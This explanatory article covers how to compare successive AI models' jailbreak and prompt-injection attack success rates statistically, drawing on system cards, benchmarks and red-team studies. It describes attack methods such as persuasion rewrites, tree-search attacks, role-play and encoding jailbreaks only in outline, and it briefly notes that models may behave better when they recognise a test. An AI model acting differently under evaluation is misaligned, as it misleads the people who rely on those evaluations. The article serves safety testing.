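OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 Instant as "comparable" to its predecessor in the six unmarked categories, meaning that the differences were not statistically significant. Readers could easily mistake this for a finding that nothing got worse. On 52 prompts, the exact test can't reach significance with fewer than six flips, so the smallest fall it can detect is 11.5 points. If six of the hate prompts got worse and two got better, the 95% interval would run from a fall of about 18 points to a rise of about 3, which is consistent with both a serious regression and no regression.

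Large improvements can also fall short of statistical significance. In August 2026, OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 Sol with an updated GPT-5.5 Instant on conversations with users under 18. The score for eating disorders rose from 63.5% to 80.8%, but OpenAI reported no statistically significant differences. A 17-point drop on that test might not be significant either.

To support the claim that a new version is no worse, the tester needs a non-inferiority test. Drug researchers use this test to show that a cheaper or gentler treatment works nearly as well as the standard one. The tester first chooses a margin, the largest acceptable rise in ASR, and then checks whether the whole confidence interval for the change in ASR lies below it.

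Suppose the margin is 2 points, and 20 of 400 prompts break each version. If five prompts break only the old version and five break only the new one, the change in ASR is 0 ± 1.5 points. The new version passes because the tester can rule out a rise of more than 2 points. If no prompt breaks both versions, the change is 0 ± 3.1 points, and the new version fails because a rise of 3 points remains plausible.

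Failing a non-inferiority test means that the tester doesn't have enough evidence to call the new version as good as the old one, not that the new version is worse. The usual remedy is to run more prompts. A new version can also pass the test despite being worse by a statistically significant amount. If 70 of 10,000 prompts break only the new version and 40 break only the old, the ASR has risen by 0.3 ± 0.2 points. The regression is almost certainly real, but well within a margin of 1 point.

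The margin has to suit the predecessor's ASR. A rise of 2 points may be tolerable from 20%, but from 0.2% it would make attacks 11 times as successful. The tester also has to set the margin before the test, because someone who has already seen a rise of 1.8 points will be tempted to decide that 2 points is acceptable. Several releases in a row could each pass while losing slightly less than the margin, and the losses would add up, which is another reason to include an older version.

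### How many prompts a comparison needs

The number of prompts determines the test's power, which is the chance that it will detect a real change of a given size. For two separate samples, a 5% threshold and 80% power, the number needed for each version is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the old and new ASRs. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% takes about 200 prompts per version. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300. In both cases the ASR doubles, but successes against the more secure model are so rare that a small set contains too few of them to compare.

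Pairing can considerably reduce the number of prompts needed. If 1.1% of prompts break only the new version and 0.1% break only the old one, the ASR still rises by one point, but about 950 prompts are enough. The reduction depends on how much the two versions' failures overlap, which the tester can estimate with a small pilot run.

Public sets of harmful prompts are mostly too small for comparing models that rarely fail. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated the power of eight of them to detect a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. AdvBench, with 520 prompts, would detect it 22.6% of the time, and HarmBench, with 400, 18.7%. The largest, with 2,100, would detect it 59.3% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,700 prompts per version if the tester looks only for an improvement, and about 4,700 for a change in either direction.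 Kaur used an unpaired test, so a developer who runs both versions on the same prompts might need fewer.

Kaur recommends that testers state, before running a test, the smallest change it should detect. If the prompt set is too small to detect that change, they find out while there is still time to add prompts. If the test then finds "no significant difference", readers can also see whether it was likely to detect a change of that size.

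### Checking many categories

A single test with a 5% threshold raises a false alarm up to 5% of the time. A system card with eight categories has eight chances to do so. If no category has changed and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95^8 = 34%

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. *MRI-Eval* (2026), which compared models on questions about medical scanners, did this for nine categories per pair of models. With nine tests, a p-value of 0.01 becomes 0.09 and is no longer significant. The Holm–Bonferroni method, which the document classification study used, gives the same protection but is less strict. It multiplies the smallest of eight p-values by eight, the next smallest by seven, and so on, stopping at the first that is no longer significant.

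Either correction makes real regressions harder to find. To test GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI replayed past ChatGPT conversations with the new model writing the last reply, and compared the rate of rule-breaking replies with that in a similar simulation of GPT-5.5. It used a 10% significance threshold and did not correct for the number of categories. Two changes stood out: disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and disallowed replies about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. At that threshold, eight independent tests would produce at least one false alarm 57% of the time.

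A loose threshold is reasonable for a first look, since a false alarm takes a few hours to investigate and a missed regression may reach millions of users. But it isn't enough to show that a particular category got worse. The best follow-up is to run both versions again on new prompts in the flagged category. The same regression is unlikely to appear twice by chance, and testing one category instead of eight leaves fewer chances for a false alarm.

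In its August card, OpenAI published new scores for the same two Instant models, which is close to a second test of GPT-5.5 Instant. The two falls it had marked in May appeared again: gore went from 81.2% to 60.4% and sexual content from 88.8% to 83.6%. For hate, both models now scored 100%. These results are consistent with the falls for gore and sexual content being real and the hate result being unreliable. It isn't a clean replication, because OpenAI warns that its graders, policies and datasets change over time, and a change in scoring could also explain the new hate scores.

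### Replies that vary

Many tests use one reply per prompt, but a second reply from the same model might give a different result. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) measured this variation in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests and sent the resulting 10,329 prompts to 20 open models, collecting ten replies each time. A grader scored every reply from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (harmful and fully helpful). Most prompts got the same score all ten times, but for nearly one in five the scores ranged from 0 to 1, and for about a quarter the gap between the highest and lowest scores was at least 0.75.

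If an attack prompt works half the time on both versions, a single reply from each will make the versions look different half the time. Suppose 80 of 400 prompts are like this, and the rest always give the same result on both. The versions are equally secure, but about 40 prompts will seem to separate them. The McNemar test remains valid because these prompts are equally likely to favor either version. But the roughly 20 that appear to break only the new version are not new weaknesses, and the chance differences widen the margin of error to 3.1 percentage points.

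With ten replies per prompt from each version, the margin shrinks to about 1 point. For each prompt, the tester subtracts the old version's attack success rate from the new version's, then averages the differences over the 400 prompts. The 4,000 replies per version shouldn't be treated as independent tests, because replies to the same prompt tend to be similar. More replies make the result for each prompt more precise but don't add new kinds of attack.

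If collecting ten replies for every prompt is impractical, the tester can repeat only the prompts on which the versions differed. A prompt that breaks the new version nine times out of ten and never breaks the old one shows a real regression. If a prompt breaks each version about half the time, the original difference came from variation in the replies. The tester shouldn't calculate a new overall ASR from these reruns, since prompts on which the versions agreed the first time may vary too. The tester can also run the predecessor twice and count how many prompts change result, which shows how much of the difference between versions could come from variation in the replies.

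Setting the temperature to zero reduces the randomness but may not remove it. Angell and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4 gave varying replies even at that setting. Models also vary between training runs, and sampling more replies from one finished model can't measure that variation.

The tester can average the ten results to estimate the ASR with one attempt, or count a prompt as successful if any of the ten replies is harmful, which gives the ASR with ten attempts. OpenAI expects its jailbreak scores to vary more as the number of allowed attempts grows, because the model and the grader both have to get every attempt right. In the GPT-5.5 Instant card, it called its jailbreak results, including a regression from GPT-5.3 Instant, "directional rather than definitive".

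### Prompts that are near copies

A large test set may contain less information than its size suggests. Many testers have built sets by putting many requests into a few templates, or by rewording the same attack. If a new version learns to recognise one template, dozens of prompts stop working at once.

In the 400-prompt example, suppose the 14 prompts that broke only the new version are variations on three role-plays, and the two that broke only the old version are unrelated. It would be more accurate to count three flips one way and two the other, which raises the p-value from 0.004 to 1. The new version may well be vulnerable to those three role-plays, but the test no longer shows that it is easier to break in general.

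Kaur uses a standard correction from survey research, the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

effective number of prompts = *n* / design effect

Here *m* is the average number of prompts in a group, and *ρ* measures how alike the results are within a group, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 25 prompts per group and a *ρ* of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 1,000 prompts give about as much information as 294 independent ones.

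Gray Swan's newer prompt injection benchmark has 1,130 attacks but only 28 scenarios, or about 40 attacks per scenario. If *ρ* were 0.1, the attacks would provide about as much information as 230 independent ones. The real *ρ* could be higher or lower, and the tester can estimate it from the results. More directly, the tester can calculate the change in ASR for each scenario and see how much it varies across the 28.

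A human expert or automated attacker that sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has carried out only one trial in Kaur's terms. A second trial would have to start again with a different person, or with a program that remembers nothing from the first run. By that standard, many expert tests have only a few trials, however many messages they involve.

Kaur gives an example from 2023 in which repeated replies made the unit of counting unclear. Anthropic collected five replies to each of 328 harmful prompts and reported that Claude 2 gave a response worse than a fixed refusal on four of the prompts. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can produce such a response. But a user receives one reply, and nobody can calculate the share of bad replies from the published figures.

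### When no attack succeeds

The most secure models sometimes have a perfect score. Anthropic tested browser agents in 129 scenarios with ten prompt injection attempts each. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, attacks succeeded in no scenarios against Claude Opus 5 and in one against Claude Opus 4.8. A difference of one scenario has a p-value of 1, so this is no evidence of improvement. The results without the safeguards are much more informative. With reasoning on, attacks succeeded in 81 scenarios against Opus 4.8 and 11 against Opus 5.

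Zero successes don't mean that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit on *p*:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The "rule of three" approximates the limit by dividing 3 by the number of trials. For 129 scenarios this gives about 2.3%, so an attacker could still succeed in about one scenario in 43. For Opus 4.8, with one success, the limit is about 3.6%. The ten attempts in each scenario are not independent, so they can't be counted as 1,290 separate trials to claim a limit of 0.23%.

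A developer might go further and say that a clean result shows the new version has halved its predecessor's failure rate. Kaur's main contribution is to calculate how strongly a clean result supports a claim of that kind. Let *p* be the higher rate and *rp* the lower one, so that *r* is 0.5 for a halving. The evidence is the ratio between the chances of a clean result at the two rates:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *rp*)]^*n*

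A ratio of 0.1 means that a clean result is ten times as likely if the lower rate is the true one. With 520 prompts and a predecessor that fails 0.1% of the time, the ratio is 0.77, because even a model that fails as often as the predecessor would get a perfect score 59% of the time. Someone who began with even odds between the two rates would then favour the lower one by only 1.3 to 1.

Turning the formula round gives the number of prompts needed for a target ratio *τ*:

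*n* = ln *τ* / ln[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *rp*)] ≈ −ln *τ* / [*p*(1 − *r*)]

The table shows how many prompts in a row must fail to break the new version before the odds that the break rate has halved rise by a given factor.

| Predecessor's failure rate | Odds shift by 2 | Odds shift by 10 | Odds shift by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
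| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The required shift in the odds depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who starts with even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. That regulator should require the odds to shift by a factor of 100. This takes fewer than a thousand prompts at a failure rate of 1%, which is easily feasible, but about 92,000 at 0.01%.

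One successful attack shows that a model can be broken, which no number of failed attacks can do. But whether a success is also better evidence of how often the model breaks depends on the failure rate. Suppose a tester sends 520 prompts to the new version to judge whether it fails as often as its predecessor or half as often. If the predecessor fails 1% of the time, the tester would expect about five successful attacks if nothing had changed. A single success therefore favours the halved rate by almost 7 to 1, and no successes favour it by 14 to 1. If the predecessor fails 0.01% of the time, one success favours the old rate by almost 2 to 1, while no successes provide almost no evidence either way.

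Kaur assumes that no one could reasonably run more than 100,000 independent prompts. If the failure rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, a test of that size with no failures shifts the odds by less than a factor of two. The 100,000 limit is a judgement about cost, and automated testing may already have made it too low for some developers. But the number of prompts needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the failure, so running ten times as many only makes it possible to test for failures that are ten times as rare.

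A better attacker helps more than a larger set of prompts. If a red-teaming campaign succeeds 90% of the time against a model with a certain weakness and 10% of the time against one without it, a failed campaign is nine times as likely when the model lacks the weakness. A fixed set would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about a failure rate of 0.1%. But a high success rate alone doesn't make an attacker useful for telling two models apart. If the attacker also succeeds 85% of the time against the model without the weakness, a failed campaign is only 1.5 times as likely when the model lacks it.

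To estimate the 90% figure, the tester needs a model known to have the weakness, such as a predecessor that broke easily. This is another reason to keep old versions available. The estimate will be too high if the attacker had practised on the predecessor, or if the new version behaves better because it recognises the test. A failed attack on the new version is then weaker evidence of security than the formula implies.

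All these limits apply only to attacks like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 questions from real chatbot users and found that the wording differed considerably. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks, so the comparison doesn't show whether the two sets differ from what real attackers send. Without such a collection, a developer can calculate the success rate of its test prompts precisely without knowing how often real attacks would succeed.

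## Comparing scores when the test set has changed

The paired tests in the last section work only if both versions were tested on the same prompts. Testers often replace their test sets after a few releases. The difference between the old and new scores then reflects changes in both the model and the prompts.

### Why test sets change

Some test sets become too easy to distinguish between models, and researchers call these sets saturated. OpenAI tests its Instant models against known prompt injections hidden in material from connected services. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 56.1%, and the next three Instant models scored 99.2%, 99.0% and 99.2%. The test recorded one large improvement but can no longer distinguish between the newer versions. Public sets saturate too. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) found that 67 of 77 models gave safe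 replies to more than 95% of the prompts in Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 prompts.

Other sets leak into training data, which can happen without anyone cheating. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, found benchmark prompts in the publicly available safety data they were training their own models on, because that data included jailbreaks collected from the internet. They removed the duplicates before testing. Leakage is one more reason an old set tends to favour the newer version.

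Testers also add new kinds of attack, and they merge or split categories when a developer's content rules change.

### How a safer model can get a worse score

Suppose a test set contains some prompts that are easy for a model to resist and some that are hard. Attacks succeed against the predecessor on 2% of the easy prompts and 20% of the hard ones. The new version is safer on both, at 1% and 15%. But the tester ran the predecessor on a set that was 80% easy, and has since switched to one that is 80% hard. The two attack success rates (ASRs) are

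predecessor, old set: 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6%

new version, new set: 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 15% = 12.2%

The ASR has more than doubled, although the new version is better at resisting every kind of prompt. Filling in the two missing combinations shows what happened:

| | Old set (80% easy) | New set (80% hard) |
|---|---|---|
| Predecessor | 5.6% | 16.4% |
| New version | 3.8% | 12.2% |

The harder prompts raised the published rate by 10.8 points and the better model lowered it by 4.2, so the tester saw a net rise of 6.6. In the terms of Chouldechova and colleagues, the two published rates estimate different quantities, so running more prompts would not make them comparable.

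Changing the test set can just as easily hide a regression. Suppose the tester had moved from the hard set to the easy one, and the new version was worse on both kinds of prompt, at 3% and 25%. The overall rate would still have fallen from 16.4% to 7.4%, which would have looked like an improvement.

### Rerunning the predecessor

The best remedy is to run the predecessor on the new set. In the example this produces the missing 16.4%, and the tester can then use a paired test on the full set without assuming anything about how difficult the prompts are. The tester does need the same predecessor, the same settings and grader for both versions, and a new set that doesn't favour either of them.

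An outside tester may not be sure that a product name still refers to the same model. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) suggests giving the model a 40-prompt test and comparing the result with its earlier record. A shift counts as real only if it exceeds the smallest difference that such a short test can detect. Comparing scores can't reveal a swap for an equally safe model, so the paper also compares individual replies with stored ones.

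It also helps to run the new version on the old set before retiring that set. If the new version does better than the old one on both sets, the improvement doesn't depend on the change of prompts.

### Comparing only the shared prompts

If the tester can't rerun the predecessor but kept its replies, they can compare the two versions on the prompts that appear in both sets. Suppose the old set had 500 prompts and 200 of them are also in the new one. The tester regrades the predecessor's 200 stored replies alongside the new version's and applies the paired test. The margin of error will be roughly 60% wider than with all 500.

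This comparison assumes that the surviving prompts are still a fair test, but they might not be, for two common reasons. The tester may have kept the prompts that broke the predecessor because they seemed the most informative, in which case the predecessor's ASR on them is 100% by construction. Or the prompts may have leaked into the new version's training data, which the tester can check by writing fresh prompts to the same specification. If the new version resists the old prompts much better than the fresh ones, it was probably trained on the old ones.

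The result also covers only the older attacks. If the tester changed the set because attackers had adopted new methods, the shared prompts don't test how either version handles those methods.

### Reweighting to a common mix

When no prompts survive but both sets use the same categories, the tester can calculate each version's ASR by category and combine the results using one set of weights:

reweighted ASR = *w*₁ × ASR₁ + *w*₂ × ASR₂ + …

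Here each *w* is a category's share of the common mix. With a mix of half easy and half hard prompts, the predecessor's ASR is 11% and the new version's is 8%, so the comparison again shows an improvement.

Reweighting assumes that prompts in the same category are equally difficult in both sets. If the new "hard" prompts are harder than the old ones, say because their writers studied recent jailbreaks, the new version might fail on 22.5% of them instead of 15%. Its reweighted ASR would be 11.75%, and the tester would again report a regression that never happened.

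The mix of prompts can determine which version scores better when one category has improved and another has got worse. Suppose the new version fails on 1% of easy prompts and 22% of hard ones, while its predecessor failed on 2% and 20%. If 80% of the prompts are easy, the new version's ASR is better, at 5.2% against 5.6%, but if 80% are hard, it is worse, at 17.8% against 16.4%. The tester should therefore fix the mix before seeing the results and publish the rate for each category.

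### Linking the sets with a model of prompt difficulty

Exam boards have a similar problem when students sit different papers in different years. They deal with it by estimating how difficult each question is, using methods known as item response theory. The simplest version is the Rasch model:

chance that a model resists a prompt = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's resistance and *b* is the prompt's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model resists half the time. Each additional unit of resistance multiplies the odds of resisting by e, or about 2.72.

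Suppose the old and new sets share some prompts, and the tester gives these a difficulty of 0. Several earlier models answered both the shared prompts and the retired ones, and their results put the retired prompts at −1. Several current models answered both the shared prompts and the new ones, and their results put the new prompts at +1. The tester can now place the two versions on one scale:

| | Predecessor on retired prompts | New version on new prompts |
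|---|---|---|
| Measured ASR | 5% | 20% |
| Odds of resisting | 19 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Natural logarithm of the odds (*θ* − *b*) | 2.94 | 1.39 |
| Prompt difficulty (*b*) | −1 | +1 |
| Resistance (*θ*) | 1.94 | 2.39 |
| Predicted ASR on shared prompts | 12.5% | 8.4% |

The new version is more resistant than the old one, even though its measured ASR is four times as high. The tester can check the last row against the actual results on the shared prompts. Without results from the other models, nobody could tell whether the new prompts were hard or the new version was weak, and linking would add nothing to a comparison on the shared prompts.

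Linking comes last because it assumes the most. The Rasch model treats every prompt as equally good at separating strong models from weak ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this on eight safety benchmarks, using replies from up to 192 models, and rejected it on all eight. Within each benchmark, some prompts separated the models about ten times as sharply as others. They and Spagliardi and colleagues therefore use a model with a second number for each prompt, its discrimination *a*:

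chance that a model resists a prompt = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

This fits better but needs results from many models. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted it to half of their models, the 25 most discriminating prompts in AdvBench kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination in the other half. Statistically restraining extreme estimates raised this to 68%. A developer with results from only five or six models would find it much harder to estimate discrimination.

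Both formulas also give each model a single resistance score, which may not be enough. Across the eight benchmarks, a single underlying ability explained 47% of the variation between models, while three explained 77%. Models that refused a larger share of harmful requests also tended to refuse a larger share of harmless ones that looked harmful. Linking a set of plain requests to a set of elaborate jailbreaks could therefore confuse one skill with another, so linking prompts of the same kind is safer.

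The shared prompts must also be equally difficult for both versions. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), which uses the same approach to compare languages, calls such prompts "anchors" and keeps only those that models handle safely between 5% and 95% of the time, because prompts outside that range provide little information. If the shared prompts leaked into the new version's training data, they are easier for that version alone, and the calculation will count its familiarity with them as general resistance.

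Linking doesn't make scores from a saturated test set reliable either. Spagliardi and colleagues report that their method separates models that all score above 95%, and that scores of 95.7% and 99.9% can be nearly five units apart on its scale. But a score of 99.9% on 1,000 prompts means a single unsafe reply, so one more or one fewer by chance could change that model's estimate a lot.

### When nobody can run the predecessor

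Once a developer has withdrawn the older model, testers have to work with what they saved. If they stored its replies, they can compare the two models on the prompts that both test sets share. They can also reweight saved scores for each category, although any errors the old grader made will remain in those scores.

If the tester has only an overall score, they need another model that can still be run on both sets. Suppose such a model has an ASR of 10% on the old set and 25% on the new one. Its odds of resisting an attack are 9 to 1 on the old set and 3 to 1 on the new one, which is three times lower. If the predecessor's odds would also be three times lower, its ASR of 5.6% on the old set corresponds to about 15.1% on the new one. This estimate is close to the true figure of 16.4%, and it correctly suggests that the new version, at 12.2%, is an improvement. But the new prompts may be unusually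 easy or hard for a single reference model, so the tester should use several and see how much the estimates differ. Without a reference model, the scores can't be compared.

A tester who knows that a model will soon be withdrawn can avoid the problem by running it on the next test set before then. Developers can also keep private copies of their old models, and anyone can keep a copy of a model whose weights are public.

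### Sets built from a model's failures

Replacing a saturated test set with prompts that still break the current model leaves plenty of room for improvement, but it biases the comparison towards the next version, because the prompts were chosen because they break the current one.

Suppose two versions are equally secure. Each breaks on 5% of a large pool of prompts, and whether a prompt breaks one version is independent of whether it breaks the other. If a tester builds a new test set from every prompt that breaks the predecessor, the predecessor's ASR on that set is 100% and the new version's is about 5%, which makes the new version look 20 times as secure.

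Rerunning the predecessor helps only to the extent that its failures were due to chance. The table shows three possible causes of the 5% failure rate. In the mixed case, 5% of prompts break a given version 80% of the time, and the rest break it 1% of the time.

| Why the predecessor failed | Predecessor, original replies | Predecessor, rerun | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only luck | 100% | 5% | 5% |
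| Luck and lasting weak points | 100% | 65% | 5% |
| Only lasting weak points | 100% | 100% | 5% |

If the failures were pure luck, the rerun removes all of the bias. In the mixed case, it removes only about a third, and the new version still looks 13 times as secure as its predecessor even though the two are equally secure.

A better test set combines failures of both versions, found with the same effort for each. In the example with only lasting weak points, each version would then have an ASR of about 51%, and the comparison would be fair. The tester could instead choose prompts before testing either version, or collect failures from models unrelated to both.

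### Weak points in identically trained models

The size of the lasting bias depends on how much two models' weak points overlap. Chang and colleagues measured this overlap with 150 small models. They used 25 collections of training data, or "data recipes", with three models pretrained separately on each. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of general text. Each of these 75 models then went through the same safety training in two separate runs, which differed only in the order of the examples.

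Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. For every pair of models, Chang and colleagues correlated the rates at which each prompt got past the models' refusals, correcting for chance variation from sampling 20 replies. A correlation of 1 would mean the two models had the same pattern of weak points. They also took the 10% of prompts that most often broke one model and checked how often those prompts broke the other. To remove the effect of luck, they chose these prompts using half of the first model's replies and scored that model on the other half.

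| What the two models share | Correlation of weak points | Second model's failure rate on the first one's weakest tenth, relative to the first | Share of reliably broken prompts that also reliably break the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 0.994 | 75.0% |
| Only the training data | 0.811 | 0.931 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 0.919 | 58.7% |

A second model trained on the same data differed from the first in its weak points almost as much as one trained on different data. Even two runs from the same random starting point had a correlation of only 0.844, because graphics chips don't do the calculations exactly the same way each time.

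The middle column shows the lasting part of the bias. A model from another run of the same recipe broke about 7% less often on the first model's weakest prompts. If the first model had an ASR of 80% on them, the other would have about 74%, and a tester might report a six-point improvement that was due entirely to how they chose the prompts. This bias is far smaller than in the example with unrelated weak points.

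The effect of sharing a pretraining run may be larger for leading models. The models in the study were easy to break, with an average failure rate of about 28% after correction for grading errors, and strong jailbreaks worked on nearly all of them. On one group of prompts, Chang and colleagues subtracted the general strength of each jailbreak and the general difficulty of each request, leaving only how well particular combinations of the two worked. Sharing a pretraining run then raised the correlation by 0.525 instead of 0.210. A leading model that resists the well-known jailbreaks may be left mostly with weaknesses to particular combinations. This is still a guess, because the largest models in the study had one billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

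The results suggest that failure-based sets are more misleading for a new generation of model than for a point release that reuses its predecessor's pretraining run. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates stayed the most effective in 67% of model pairs that shared a pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs that shared just the data. Real point releases change the content of the safety training as well as its order, so their weak points probably overlap less than the 0.984 implies.

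When Chang and colleagues compared two data recipes using one model from each, they got the opposite order from the full averages 23.4% of the time. So when a developer tests whether a new recipe is safer, a small improvement may be due to chance rather than the recipe. This doesn't matter to a customer choosing between two finished models.

### OpenAI's production benchmarks

OpenAI's results for GPT-5.5 Instant, discussed in the last section, come from its Production Benchmarks. OpenAI introduced these because its older "Standard" tests had become "relatively saturated", and built them around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. OpenAI warns that the error rates are not typical of ordinary use.

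OpenAI does not name the models whose failures it used. If GPT-5.3 Instant was one of them, the test set favours GPT-5.5 Instant. Its scores for gore and sexual content then fell despite that advantage, and its small improvements in other categories are less convincing. If the failures came only from older models, neither version has an obvious advantage.

OpenAI also merged its "hate" and "harassment" categories and removed the overlap between them. Merging categories can change a score even when the model stays the same. Suppose a model gave safe replies to 95% of 100 hate prompts and 80% of 50 harassment prompts. Its score on the combined 150 is 90%, which is five points below the old hate score. Because OpenAI removed the overlap, readers couldn't calculate the merged score from the old ones even if they knew how many prompts each category had. But OpenAI also gives merged-category scores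 for three earlier Instant models, so readers can compare those models without the old scores. Renaming "violence" to "gore" didn't affect comparisons because the test stayed the same.

OpenAI used the latest versions of those earlier models rather than the ones it originally released. This suits someone deciding whether to upgrade today, but it can give a different answer from a comparison with the models at launch. If a predecessor scored 90% at launch and 94% after an update, a new model at 92% scores higher than the launch version but lower than the updated one.

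Comparing scores from different system cards is even riskier. GPT-5.5 Instant's score for gore in the August card is 26.3 points lower than GPT-5.3 Instant's in the May card, a larger fall than the one within either card. OpenAI avoided a similar problem in its health tests. When it changed the scoring to remove an advantage for longer answers, it recalculated the earlier models' scores to match.

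### The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops shared AI benchmarks, has changed almost every part of its jailbreak benchmark since the first version. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, introduced version 0.5 in October 2025. They sent harmful requests to each system twice, once in plain form and once disguised by known jailbreaks, and reported the "resilience gap":

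resilience gap = share of safe replies to plain requests − share of safe replies under attack

The gap measures how much jailbreaks reduce the share of safe replies, not how secure the system is. Suppose a new version raises that share from 90% to 98% on plain requests and from 80% to 84% under attack. Attacks now succeed less often, but the gap has grown from 10 points to 14. A comparison between versions should therefore also include the attack success rate (ASR).

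Across 39 unnamed systems, the share of safe replies fell from 79.89% to 60.07%. Goel and colleagues noticed that a few jailbreaks caused much of the drop and that the weaker ones made the average drop smaller. Adding more weak jailbreaks would have made every system look more resilient.

Version 0.7 addressed this weakness but included no scores. In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) replaced the loose labels of version 0.5 with a classification that puts each jailbreak in exactly one category based on how it works, such as by role-play or by encoding the request. They argue that famous styles such as role-play tend to be overrepresented in informal collections, and that a model may appear more robust because the mix of attacks has changed. Fixed categories make it possible to balance the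 mix or reweight it later.

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, then ran the full benchmark with this classification. The mix of attacks matters because role-play and template attacks produced unsafe replies 35.7% of the time, while encoding tricks and several other categories did so only 12% to 15% of the time.

| | Version 0.5 | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
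| Systems tested | 39, unnamed | 8, named |
| Plain requests | 1,200 in 12 categories | 264 in 11 categories |
| Grader | One model | Several models working in stages |
| Unsafe replies to plain requests | 20.11% | 11.08% |
| Unsafe replies under attack | 39.93% | 18.65% |
| Resilience gap | 19.8 points | 7.57 points |

The gap fell by more than half, but Maple and colleagues warn against reading this as an improvement in safety, because the systems, requests, attacks and grader all changed. The choice of systems alone could account for much of the fall. In version 1.0, the three smaller systems had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the result from version 0.5, so the other five must have averaged about zero.

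Three of those larger systems, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, even gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than to plain requests. They may have detected the jailbreaks, failed to interpret the disguised requests, or given disguised answers that the grader misread. MLCommons's choice of requests may also have contributed. It kept only requests that, in plain form, had drawn unsafe replies from at least two of 12 models, which tends to raise the plain failure rate and so shrink the gap.

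The attacks may also have been slightly unfair to Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the eight systems in the results. MLCommons chose the settings for each attack by trying them on three models, including Qwen, which had also helped write the prompts for one attack. Maple and colleagues say that Qwen's gap may be too large as a result, but that removing that one attack would not change its grade.

Readers also can't correct the two results for grading errors. On a sample that people had labelled, the version 1.0 grader wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe replies as unsafe. It can't have made errors at that rate across the whole benchmark, because it flagged only 18.65% of all replies under attack. The labelled replies must have been harder to judge than most, so the error rate on them doesn't apply to the rest.

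MLCommons also grades each system by comparing its rate of unsafe replies with that of a reference system on the same test. A system earns "Good", for example, if its rate is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference's. Like the method of using a third model, this relies on a harder test raising both rates. But grades can be compared across versions of the test only if the reference system stays the same, and MLCommons chose the reference for version 1.0 from that version's own small group of systems.

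The scores from the two versions therefore can't be placed on one scale. All the systems have public weights, so MLCommons could run both versions of the benchmark on the same systems and measure how much harder or easier the test became. It will face the same problem with version 1.1, for which it plans a new grader, more attacks, and requests drawn from a private collection. The first two versions used public requests, which developers can train on. Private requests should make that less likely, but they will also leave fewer requests in common with the earlier versions, so rerunning the eight systems from version 1.0 would be the most reliable way to link the results.

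## What comparisons of successive versions have found

In published comparisons, OpenAI and several research groups have found newer models harder to break, but two detailed studies from 2026 each found a model that was easier to break than the one before it. How far to trust each finding depends largely on problems already described: changes in the attackers, filter effects wrongly attributed to the model, weak graders, and attacks collected on older models.

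### Three Claude models

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) sent the same 7,826 harmful requests to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Franco heads the AI security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, which is independent of Anthropic.

Two kinds of attack ran in full against all three models. In the persuasion attack, an uncensored open model rewrites the request once, for example as a question from a researcher or a compliance team, without seeing the target's reply. In the tree search, the attacker writes several versions of the request, reads the replies, drops the weakest and develops the rest, for up to three rounds. An automated scorer flagged possible successes, and five models from five companies then reread them. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of the five labelled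 the reply harmful.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Both together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

The attack success rate halved between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, then tripled between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Only the second change is between a model and its direct successor. Opus 4.8 belongs to a different product line, and its successor, Opus 5, resisted prompt injection better.

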